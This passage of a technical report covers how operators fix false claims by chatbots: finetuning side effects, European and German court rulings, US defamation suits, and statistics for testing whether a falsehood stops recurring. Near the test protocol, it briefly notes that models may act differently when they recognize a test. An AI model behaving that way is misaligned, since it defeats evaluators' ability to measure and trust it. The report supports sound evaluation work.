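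Training on synthetic documents can also make a model run on after it has answered. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report this from their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Their trained models sometimes answered normally but then continued into random tokens or text that looked like a web page. This happened in 2% to 10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and almost never with Kimi K2.5. Adding stop tokens to the documents was not enough to fix it. They had not been tracking general abilities, but when a reader asked, they ran two benchmarks and found a regression.

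Højmark and Scheurer wanted the implanted fact to come up as often as possible, so they left out the tag and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. An operator that keeps both should have fewer problems, but could easily repeat one of their mistakes. The model that wrote their documents kept using the invented name "Sarah Chen", which appeared 439,000 times. If that happened in documents about Alder Valley Solar, the chatbot might learn the right founding year along with a founder who doesn't exist. Højmark and Scheurer reduced the repetition by giving the model a list of names and phrases to avoid.

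### Side effects of notices and retrieved records

A correction in the system prompt or in a retrieved record doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the text also removes its side effects. While the text is in place, it can cause regressions only in conversations where it is in the model's context, which for a system prompt correction means every conversation.

Researchers have measured these regressions less often. With a new fact in the prompt, Cohen and colleagues' model often declined to answer related questions, and Sutradhar and Roger's often named the prompt as its source, which would puzzle a user who can't see the prompt. The regression that matters most for the lawsuit claim is that a notice denying one event could make a model deny similar events that did happen, and neither study tested for this.

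Ren and colleagues found that a correction stored for retrieval can change the wording of many answers to unrelated questions, though on one model the average score on such questions did not change. Many of the changes may have been harmless, but neither result shows how many right answers became wrong while others improved.

### Counting changes in both directions

To find out, the operator can put the same control questions to the old and new systems and compare the answers question by question. Suppose it asks 2,000 questions, with these results:

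| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system right** | 1,670 | 30 |
| **Old system wrong** | 12 | 288 |

Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.1%. Both systems answered the same questions, but a test that treats the two percentages as results from separate sets of questions ignores this. Such a test gives a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the correction had no real effect) of about 0.43, so the drop would look like noise.

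McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the answers that changed. If the correction does as much good as harm, each of the 42 changed answers is equally likely to have gone either way, so there should be about 21 in each direction. With *b* for the newly wrong answers and *c* for the newly right ones, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12}=\frac{324}{42}\approx 7.7$$

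The corresponding *p*-value is about 0.0055, so the loss is probably real. An exact calculation, which treats the 42 changed answers like coin tosses, gives about 0.008 and is the better choice when few answers have changed.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 30 answers became wrong and 30 others became right, accuracy would stay at 85.0% and the statistic would be zero. The operator should therefore read every newly wrong answer, whatever the test shows.

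The operator should also count the changes separately for each group of questions. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 questions concern similar companies, and that 20 of these answers became wrong and one became right. The statistic for this group is 19²/21, or about 17.2, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. Among the other 1,800 questions, ten answers became wrong and 11 became right, so accuracy hardly changed. An operator that checked only these general questions would have missed almost all of the harm. The operator should choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that looks bad.

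The choice of questions can also create false regressions. A chatbot that samples its tokens may answer a question correctly 80% of the time. If the operator keeps only the questions that the old system got right in a single run, about a fifth of such questions will come out wrong in the next run, even without a correction. None of the kept questions can change from wrong to right, so the test will report a net loss. The operator can avoid this by choosing questions without looking at the old system's answers. Running the old system twice also shows how many answers change by chance.

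The test also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of a question about Alder Valley Roofing are not, so the operator should combine their results into one. Whoever judges the answers should not know which system wrote them.

### Control questions for Alder Valley Solar

The table divides the 2,000 questions into four groups. For requests in the third group, an answer counts as right only if it mentions neither the claim nor the correction.

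| Group | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 100 | Did a supplier sue Alder Valley Solar in 2021? Where is its head office? |
| Similar subjects | 200 | When did Alder Valley Roofing start? Which other installers has the attorney general sued? |
| Topic unasked | 200 | Write a short profile of Alder Valley Solar. How do I choose a solar installer? |
| General ability | 1,500 | Arithmetic, coding, formatting instructions, facts from other fields |

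The operator should choose which test questions to emphasize based on the remedy. After a weight edit, the questions about the same company matter most. After fine-tuning, the operator should ask more questions about firms with similar names. If it used synthetic documents, it should add questions about whether named companies exist and check that long answers end properly. For a notice or a retrieved record, the profiles and the real lawsuits matter most.

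The operator has to check the expected answers against court records and company registers, because the old system's answers may have been wrong too. The operator also needs to ask about many real lawsuits, both against Alder Valley Solar and against other firms, because a model that had learned to deny every lawsuit would pass any test that covered only the invented one.

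## What courts and regulators require when a model states a falsehood

An operator that has corrected a false claim may still have to satisfy a regulator or a judge. What it has to show depends on whether European data protection law, a German court order or American defamation law applies. None of the three specifies how often a model may repeat a falsehood and still count as corrected.

### Data protection law in Europe

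The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. Under Article 5(1)(d), whoever processes this information must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Violations can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

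The Austrian privacy organization noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the accuracy rule. The first, from 2024, concerned a person's date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Blocking only suppresses the wrong date, so it is hard to call that rectification. OpenAI could argue that blocking amounts to erasure, which Article 5 also accepts, but that argument works only if the model itself holds nothing that needs erasing.

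The second complaint came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. He asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. ChatGPT invented the crime but correctly stated his home town and the number and sex of his children. When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply.

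When noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT could already search the web and no longer told the story. noyb wrote only that search might make the story less likely to return. It asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. So noyb doesn't consider the falsehood fully corrected if ChatGPT gives a better answer from retrieved pages but the underlying model is unchanged.

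Both complaints ended up with the Irish regulator. noyb's file on the first, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending more than 18 months after filing. About ten months after Holmen's complaint was filed, noyb's file on it listed no decision. Until a regulator decides such a case, operators have only the text of the law to go by.

OpenAI accepts requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers. Applicants must explain why the information is wrong and prove their identity, and OpenAI decides case by case, according to 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of AI defamation disputes. If OpenAI grants a request, it removes the data rather than correcting the answer.

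### Whether weights contain personal data

If the weights contain personal data, an operator that corrects only the prompt or the search results still holds the incorrect data. If the weights don't contain personal data, only the answers matter, and a notice or a correction record could be enough.

The argument that language models don't store personal data starts from how they work. OpenAI explains, in a passage that noyb quotes, that the model "learns how words tend to appear in context with other words". Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and none of them is an entry for Holmen that someone could look up and correct. Hamburg's data protection authority took this position in a 2024 discussion paper, but said that people keep their rights over what a system outputs.

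The opposing argument is that data may still be present in a form nobody can read. A compressed file is unreadable until software unpacks it, and if a question reliably makes a model output someone's date of birth, the model must contain the date in some form. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, took a middle position in December 2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, including by asking questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

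The technical evidence doesn't settle the legal question, but it suggests that the answer could depend on the falsehood. When a model gives the same wrong date in 95 of 100 answers under every wording, it is natural to say that the date is in the weights. Holmen's case looks different because the model probably made up the murders to fill a gap, as Sadi and colleagues found models doing with obscure subjects. The true details about his family may have come from the weights, though The Decoder reports that their origin is unclear. There may never have been a stored false record to rectify, in which case an order to correct the weights would require OpenAI to teach the model something new about a private person.

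### German orders not to repeat a claim

The GDPR's accuracy rule protects only people, so companies can't rely on it. In Germany, they can sue under a right that protects their business reputation, and a court can ban the statement.

Hamburg's regional court issued such a ban against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). In August 2025, Grok's account on the social network X had answered a user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with a note that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but it offered no evidence. The court held that xAI had made Grok's posts its own by presenting them on the account. It also rejected the idea that readers discount what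 an AI writes, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

The order forbids xAI to make or spread the claim about Campact as it appeared in that post. Each breach is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. heise online's *LG Hamburg* explains that xAI must now ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim. German courts generally interpret such bans as covering statements with the same core content, so a reworded version can also be a breach.

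A May 2026 judgment by LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, covers correction much more fully. A publishing house and its subsidiary sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered yes and described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never took place. It cited a law firm's article that was about other companies and didn't mention the publishers, so this was a case of the entity conflation described earlier.

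The timeline matters for any operator that receives a complaint:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 20 and 26 | Searches produced the false overviews |
| February 2 | The publishers sent a warning letter. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that email address, and they then used its online form |
| February 10 | A new search produced an overview that was similar in important respects |
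| February 24 | Google asked for more information |
| By the hearing on April 23 | The overviews had changed, and some warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm |

The last of these is close to a model correction. It removes the claim and explains the mix-up, much like the notice about Alder Valley Solar. The court still issued the ban. It accepted that the original overviews no longer appeared but found that the algorithms could produce them again, which Google's own account did not rule out. The court added that Google had not signed an undertaking, a formal promise not to repeat the claims, backed by a contractual penalty.

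So in the court's view, a signature would have removed the risk of repetition. Test results might have reduced that risk, but nothing in the judgment suggests that a low measured rate would have been enough. The ban covers eight claims about the publishing house and most of the same claims about the subsidiary, with the same maximum penalty as in Hamburg. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal.

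German law normally treats search engines more leniently. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is liable only after someone has notified it of a manifest violation (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The Munich court refused Google this protection because the overview was a new answer containing statements that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court was willing to consider that a duty to check an overview might begin only with a complaint, but Google had received two. The duty was not limited to obvious errors, because Google could compare the overview with the pages it cited.

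In a third German case, the operator's fix worked but did not prevent a ban. A chatbot on an aesthetic clinic's website told visitors that the two doctors in charge were specialists in plastic surgery, which they were not. After a consumer group complained, the clinic took the chatbot offline. It then added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and a filter that suppressed the word. The false answers stopped, but the clinic would not sign an undertaking, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm banned the claims in 2026. The judges treated the successful fix as proof that the clinic had controlled the chatbot all along.

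DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that a chatbot is a third party. According to CMS, the clinic would have been responsible even if the chatbot had worked only from correct data, so the accuracy of the clinic's own pages did not matter. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the rule may still change.

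Not every AI answer counts as the operator's own statement. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) contrasts the Munich judgment with one from Berlin four days later, in a trademark dispute over cheap imitations of branded perfumes. In the Berlin case, Google's AI overview stayed close to the search results and linked a source for each statement, and the court did not treat its use of the brand names as Google's own advertising. The case raised a different legal question, so it only weakly supports the idea that sticking to the sources protects an operator from a ban on false claims.

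### Notice and fault in defamation cases

In an early demand for a correction, lawyers for the Australian mayor Brian Hood gave OpenAI 28 days in 2023 to fix ChatGPT's false description of him as a convicted criminal. By February 2024 he had dropped his plan to sue, mainly because of the cost. 蕃新聞 cites a newspaper report that a newer version of ChatGPT described him differently, while an older one returned an error message when asked about him. No court decided whether OpenAI's correction of one version or its block on the other was enough.

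In the United States, a defamation plaintiff generally has to prove that a false statement of fact harmed their reputation and that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. A correction therefore matters mainly as evidence of how careful the company was.

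Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, lost his case against OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and it falsely reported that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The court found that the journalist had not believed the answer and that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters had failed to prove negligence or any harm. Operators can learn little about correction from the case, because the decision depended on a single answer to one sceptical reader. An operator would find it harder to defend a false claim that many customers read and believed.

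The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is much closer to that. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. A letter served with the complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back in January 2026 because Google had acted too late. That ruling was procedural, and no decision on the substance had been found by November 15, 2026.

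A company's response after learning of the error could matter more in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025). Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products spread false statements about him for nearly two years, including accusations of sexual assault. A written complaint can give a company the knowledge that actual malice requires, at least about the statements listed in the complaint. If those statements keep appearing for months, the plaintiff can argue that the company was reckless. The company's natural defence would be a dated record of real attempts to fix them.

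In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that she applied ordinary defamation rules and left the new questions for later, including whether a chatbot's statements about its own programming can be evidence. Starbuck says Google's chatbot generated a statement that the company had deliberately built in a bias against him. The judge called the theory sensational but would not discard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Given what is known about hallucinations, such a statement should carry little weight, since a model can fabricate motives as easily as events such as lawsuits.

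Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar claims. They settled in August 2025, and under the settlement he became an adviser to the company on political bias and hallucinations. No court had awarded damages in any of these American cases, or in Hood's, by mid-November 2026.

### Which errors the law reaches

Alder Valley Solar's two claims would fare very differently in these courts.

| Law | Invented lawsuit | Wrong founding year |
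|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Doesn't protect the company, though an owner named in the story could complain | Doesn't protect the company |
| German injunction | A ban is likely unless the operator can show that the lawsuit is real | The company would have to prove the error, and it may do too little harm to justify a ban |
| US defamation | Possible if the company proves fault | Unlikely, because the error hardly harms its reputation |

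The Munich judgment supports the German entries. The publishers also objected to a statement that they worked with a certain debt collector, but LG München I refused to ban it. The statement wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

Except for the first noyb complaint, which concerned a date of birth, every case described here involves a damaging story or a false credential, and most of these call for a retraction. Operators therefore face the greatest legal pressure to make retractions, the kind of correction for which they have the least evidence.

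### No repetition or reasonable steps

Under the German orders, a single repetition of the claim is a breach. The GDPR's accuracy rule and the American negligence standard are closer to a duty to take reasonable steps, so one later repetition doesn't by itself show that the operator did too little.

For a system whose answers vary by chance, the difference is large. Let *R* be the recurrence rate after the correction and *N* the number of relevant answers the system gives. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one repetition is

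$$P(\text{at least one repetition})=1-(1-R)^N$$

Suppose a correction lowers the rate for the Alder Valley lawsuit from 28% to 0.1%, and users ask 5,000 relevant questions a year. The operator should expect about five repetitions that year, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. For a 95% chance of no repetitions, *R* would have to be about one in 97,000. The company can also look for a breach itself. If it asks the question 1,000 times, it has a 63% chance of catching one, and a saved copy of the answer may be all the evidence it needs.

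Under the Hamm order, the penalty applies to each *culpable* contravention, and German law generally requires at least negligence before a court can impose a fine. A repeated falsehood may therefore not lead to one. An operator that had removed the source, added a notice and tested the result could argue that the one remaining false answer in a thousand was not its fault. A court might reply that the operator could have switched off AI answers about the company. It is still unclear how courts will resolve this for a chatbot. The maximum fine is €250,000, so a first contravention may cost far less.

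The suitable remedy also differs between the two duties. Under a ban, the safest choice is to filter the company's name. Filtering a person's name would be a poor response to a rectification request, because the person is entitled to accurate data. An operator that faces both duties could correct the claim and add a narrower filter that checks only for the banned statement.

Under a duty of reasonable steps, the operator's records matter most. In the Munich case, the explanatory overview would have counted in Google's favour, but the similar overview eight days after the warning letter would have counted against it. An operator should therefore record when a complaint arrived, whether it could reproduce the claim, which layer it changed, and how often the claim appeared before and after the change. It should also accept complaints sent to any of its addresses and keep testing after the first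 fix, since a company that knows its model still repeats the claim in one answer out of ten will struggle to argue that its steps were reasonable.

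## How much testing it takes to call a claim corrected

The law doesn't specify how rare a falsehood has to become before an operator may call it corrected, so the operator needs a definition of its own that other people can check. The obvious measure is the recurrence rate *R* over a stated population of questions:

$$R=\sum_q w(q)\,P(\text{target claim}\mid q)$$

Here *w*(*q*) is the share of relevant questions that take the form *q*, and *P* is the probability that the full product makes the target claim in reply.

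A system can repeat a false claim at very different rates for different populations of requests. Suppose that 90% of relevant requests to the Alder Valley chatbot ask for a profile of the company, 8% ask whether anyone has sued it, and 2% assume that the attorney general sued it. If the corrected system repeats the lawsuit claim in 0.1%, 1% and 20% of its answers to these groups, respectively, *R* is 0.57%. A tester who gave the three groups equal weight would report 7%, and one who only asked for profiles would report 0.1%.

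The operator also has to define what counts as repeating the falsehood. A response that denies the lawsuit doesn't count, and neither does one that gives a different wrong founding year. The recurrence rate misses that second error, so the operator should report efficacy alongside it.

Calling a falsehood corrected is a claim about every question that could elicit it, but a test covers only a sample of those questions. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The broader measure needs wider error margins because the choice of test questions adds uncertainty. Alder Valley Solar needs the broader measure because its customers will word their questions differently from the tester.

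### Why a few clean answers prove little

If each answer independently repeats the claim with probability *R*, the chance that none of *n* answers repeats it is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. Even a system that repeats the claim 10% of the time therefore has a 35% chance of giving ten answers without it.

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for *R*:

$$(1-R)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-R)=\ln 0.05\approx -3\quad\Rightarrow\quad R\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

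The last step works because ln(1 − *R*) is close to −*R* when *R* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It gives an upper bound with 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

| Clean answers | Upper bound on *R* | Repetitions still possible in a million relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
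| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound for ten answers comes from the exact formula because the approximation is poor for small samples. The lawsuit claim originally appeared in 28% of answers, so ten answers without it are barely enough to show a change. A chatbot that passes 3,000 trials could still repeat the claim 1,000 times a month if it receives a million relevant questions in that time.

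If one answer in the test fails, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 answers. Rerunning the test to get a clean result invalidates the bound. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test of 300 answers, but about a 40% chance if the operator runs the test up to ten times and reports the first clean run.

Medicine has long used the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as part of the regulatory requirements for drug safety, and warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The bound depends only on the size of the trial, so a perfect correction tested 300 times still gets a bound of 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of zero events to ask how many patients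 the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. For a language model, thoroughness depends on how varied the questions are and how accurately the answers are graded.

### Repeated answers to the same wording

The rule of three assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same wording are not. A corrected model may always give 2014 when asked directly for the founding year, yet give 2009 whenever a user misspells the company's name. Asking the direct question another hundred times would not reveal the error.

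Suppose the tester asks each wording *m* times, and the correlation between answers to the same wording is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the wording makes no difference, and 1 means that each wording either always fails or never does. The variance of the measured rate is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of answers by *D* gives the effective sample size. With 30 wordings asked ten times each and an assumed correlation of 0.5, *D* is 5.5. The 300 answers are then worth about 55 independent ones, and the bound is 5.5% instead of 1%. The table gives the bound for other designs at the same correlation.

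| Wordings | Times each | Answers | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same 30 wordings hardly improves the bound, while asking 300 different wordings once each improves it more than fivefold without using more compute. The wordings have to be truly different, because 300 versions of one sentence, written by a language model in a single batch, may all succeed or fail together.

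Testers have to assume a value for the correlation because a test with no failures provides no information about it. Ashley, Lee and Barden explain the problem for auditors at the US Government Accountability Office in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*. The usual formula for the effective sample size divides *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), where *p̂* is the observed failure rate, by the estimated variance of *p̂*. With no failures, both are zero, so the result is undefined. The standard procedure then uses the raw number of observations, as if they were independent.

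The rule of three can badly understate the failure rate when failures cluster. For example, suppose a population consists of groups of 100 units, and every unit fails in 10% of the groups while none fails in the rest. An auditor who checks every unit in ten random groups has a 35% chance of finding no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3%, based on 1,000 clean units, when the true rate is 10%.

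Resampling doesn't solve the problem either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles related paraphrases by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. This works when some answers fail, but if none do, every resample will also have no failures, and the calculated uncertainty would be zero.

The operator can estimate ρ from answers collected before the correction, when the claim still appeared, but the correction may have changed ρ. A fix that works for most wordings and fails completely for a few raises the correlation.

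*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides a rough comparison from ordinary benchmarks. On MGSM, a set of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, allowing for related questions raised the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. This implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. Repeated answers to an identical wording should agree more than answers to translations do, so a correlation of 0.5 is plausible, but nobody has measured it for corrected claims. A cautious operator can assume a correlation of 1. Then 30 wordings count as 30 trials however often the tester repeats them, and the bound is about 10%.

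An operator with access to the weights can sometimes avoid repeated sampling. Miller recommends reading the next-token probabilities when the model answers without reasoning first. If the model gives "2009" a probability of 0.0004 after "Alder Valley Solar's founding year is", the operator can get that figure from one calculation instead of estimating it from thousands of samples. This works for a year in a fixed position but not for the lawsuit, which a model can describe in many ways.

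### When the grader makes mistakes

Someone has to decide whether each answer repeats the claim, and for thousands of answers this is usually another language model. A grader that misses repetitions makes the system look better than it is. If it catches a share *s* of them, the bound becomes

$$R\lesssim\frac{3D}{n\,s}$$

A grader that catches 80% turns a bound of 1% into 1.25%. With the 30 wordings asked ten times each, 5.5% becomes 6.9%.

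Graders also raise false alarms, which matter more when the model rarely repeats the claim. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated the accuracy of a GPT-5.4 grader that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. It correctly classified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs. If the true recurrence rate were 0.1%, a test of 3,000 answers would contain about three real repetitions, and a grader with these error rates would wrongly flag about 96 of the other answers. Nearly all the flagged answers would therefore be false alarms.

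One solution is to correct for both kinds of error mathematically. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula from 1978 for imperfect medical tests. With *u* for the share of clean answers that the grader wrongly flags and *F* for the share of all answers that it flags, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{F-u}{s-u}$$

People label a smaller set of answers to provide *s* and *u*, and the uncertainty in these two numbers widens the confidence interval.

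Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test of whether the failure rate is below a tolerance τ. The system passes if the flagged share is below

$$\tau'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\tau'(1-\tau')}{n}+\tau^2\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}+(1-\tau)^2\frac{u(1-u)}{n_0}},\qquad \tau'=u+(s-u)\tau$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of failures in the labelled set and *n*₀ is the number of clean answers. The method limits the chance of certifying a bad system to 5%, even though people label only a small share of the answers.

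Feng and colleagues' method isn't well suited to a rare claim. Suppose the GPT-5.4 grader checks 3,000 answers, with a tolerance of 1% and a labelled set of 100 answers that repeat the claim and 200 clean ones. At this grader's error rates, the system passes only if the grader flags fewer than 1.9% of its answers. But the grader flags about 3.2% of clean answers, so even a system that never repeated the claim would almost certainly fail. Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a tolerance of 25%, where a few false alarms matter much less.

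For a single claim, it is simpler to have a person read every flagged answer, about 100 out of 3,000. This takes perhaps two hours and removes the false alarms. Only the misses remain, and the formula with *s* accounts for them.

Measuring *s* requires examples of repetitions, which a corrected system rarely produces. The old system's answers can supply them, but a grader may be less accurate on the new system's answers. Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models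 could even reverse which one appeared more accurate.

Any repetitions of the claim that remain after a correction may be subtler than the old ones, such as a remark that the company "has had trouble with the state", and the grader may miss them. An operator can measure how many it catches by adding the claim in different ways to 100 clean answers from the corrected system and mixing these in with the rest. If the grader catches 80 of the 100, its true detection rate could be as low as about 72%, which would raise an upper bound of 1% on the repetition rate to about 1.4%.

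Adding a second grading model helps more than improving the first one's instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models grade the safety of 141 answers under several versions of the instructions. Disagreement between graders about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for less than 5%. The usual standard error, which ignores such differences, was 43% too small. Adding test questions doesn't remove error caused by the choice of grader, so an operator that relies on one model can get a narrow but wrong confidence interval from a very large test.

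### A test protocol for Alder Valley Solar

Official guidance covers most parts of such a test but not the pass mark. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to keep the final test questions separate from those used for tuning, check model graders against people, and work out in advance how many questions they need. It also recommends recording the plan before collecting data (preregistration). But it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a recurrence rate measures, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on benchmark tests in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March.

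For the solar company, the operator could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the plan.** It defines a repetition, names the population of questions, and sets the pass marks and the number of runs before anyone sees a corrected answer.
2. **Measure the old system.** The test should find the lawsuit in roughly 28% of answers to questions like the original ones. If it finds none, the test is faulty, and a clean result after the correction would mean nothing.
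3. **Separate the builders from the testers.** Whoever writes the notice, record or training data gets one set of questions to work with and never sees the final set.
4. **Collect varied questions.** Real user questions are best. If there are too few, several people should write more without seeing each other's, covering the wordings, consequences and challenges described in earlier sections.
5. **Test the product that users get.** This means the real system prompt, search, conversation history and sampling settings, and the compressed model if that is what the operator will release.
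6. **Grade the answers.** Two different models look for the claim, and a person reads everything that either of them flags, along with a random sample of the rest.
7. **Apply the pass marks once.** If the system fails, the builders may study the failures, but those questions then belong to the working set and the next test needs new ones.
8. **Sample live conversations after release.** The operator also repeats the full test after the changes to the model, its sources or the facts that an earlier section lists.

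Testing the full product matters because even a harmless instruction can undo a correction. Yang and colleagues tested edited versions of Llama 3 8B with and without an instruction before the question, using the same lenient scoring. Adding the instruction lowered the score of GRACE, one of the five editing methods, from 99.8% to 41.2%. The other four methods lost between 5 and 7 points.

Testing at temperature zero can hide a failure completely. If three in ten users see a wrong year but the right year is more probable, the wrong year would not appear in the test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results less noisy.

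Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting any sign of this, and notes that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Using questions copied from real users, with their typos and irrelevant details, should make the test harder to recognize.

The table shows a possible set of pass marks for the lawsuit claim. The bounds assume independent questions and graders that catch 80% of repetitions.

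| Test set | Questions | Pass mark | Upper bound after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' wordings | 400 | No repetition | 0.9% |
| Consequences | 100 | No answer relies on the lawsuit | 3.8% |
| Challenges and conflicting pages | 100 | The model never accepts the claim | 3.8% |
| Controls | 2,000 | Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, allowing for error | Not applicable |

The controls must meet a stricter standard than showing no significant loss on McNemar's test, because a small set of questions can easily miss a real loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets the largest acceptable change in advance and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the earlier example with 2,000 control questions, accuracy fell by 0.9 points and the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval for the loss was about 1.4 points, so the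 system would fail a one-point limit but pass a two-point limit.

Requiring zero repetitions will also reject some good corrections. A system that repeats the claim in 0.2% of answers has only about a 53% chance of passing the 400-question test. For a less damaging error, such as a wrong founding year, the operator could instead allow up to two failures in 800 questions. The upper bound on the repetition rate is still about 1%, but the same system passes 86% of the time. The operator has to choose this rule before running the test.

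Live conversations are the best sample of what users ask, and grading them after release can tighten the bound. An operator that grades 100 relevant answers a month has a 98% chance of noticing within a month if the recurrence rate has risen to 5%, and a 55% chance if the rate is 1%. Grading all 5,000 relevant answers in a year without finding a repetition would lower the bound to about 0.075%, if the answers are close to independent. No test before release is likely to do as well, because nobody can write thousands of truly different questions about one small installer.

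### Four standards for "corrected"

Published studies, courts and operators use the word "corrected" for quite different achievements.

| Standard | What it detects | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question gets a right answer | A correction that had no effect | A few minutes | Other wordings, consequences and rare repetitions |
| The recurrence rate is below a stated bound | Repetitions in the questions that users ask | Hundreds or thousands of varied questions and a checked grader | Questions outside the population, and rates below the bound |
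| The model holds the corrected belief deeply | An old claim that returns in reasoning or under pressure | Long conversations, related tasks and, for probes, access to the weights | How often users see the claim |
| The claim never appears again | Any repetition, at any time | Permanent monitoring or blocking | Whether users get a correct answer instead |

Asking the model the original question can show that a correction failed, but it isn't enough to show that the correction worked. The score also depends on how the answers are graded. When Gu and colleagues switched from exact matching to a model grader, AlphaEdit's efficacy rose from 78.0% to 84.4%, while RLEdit's fell from 72.5% to 58.9%.

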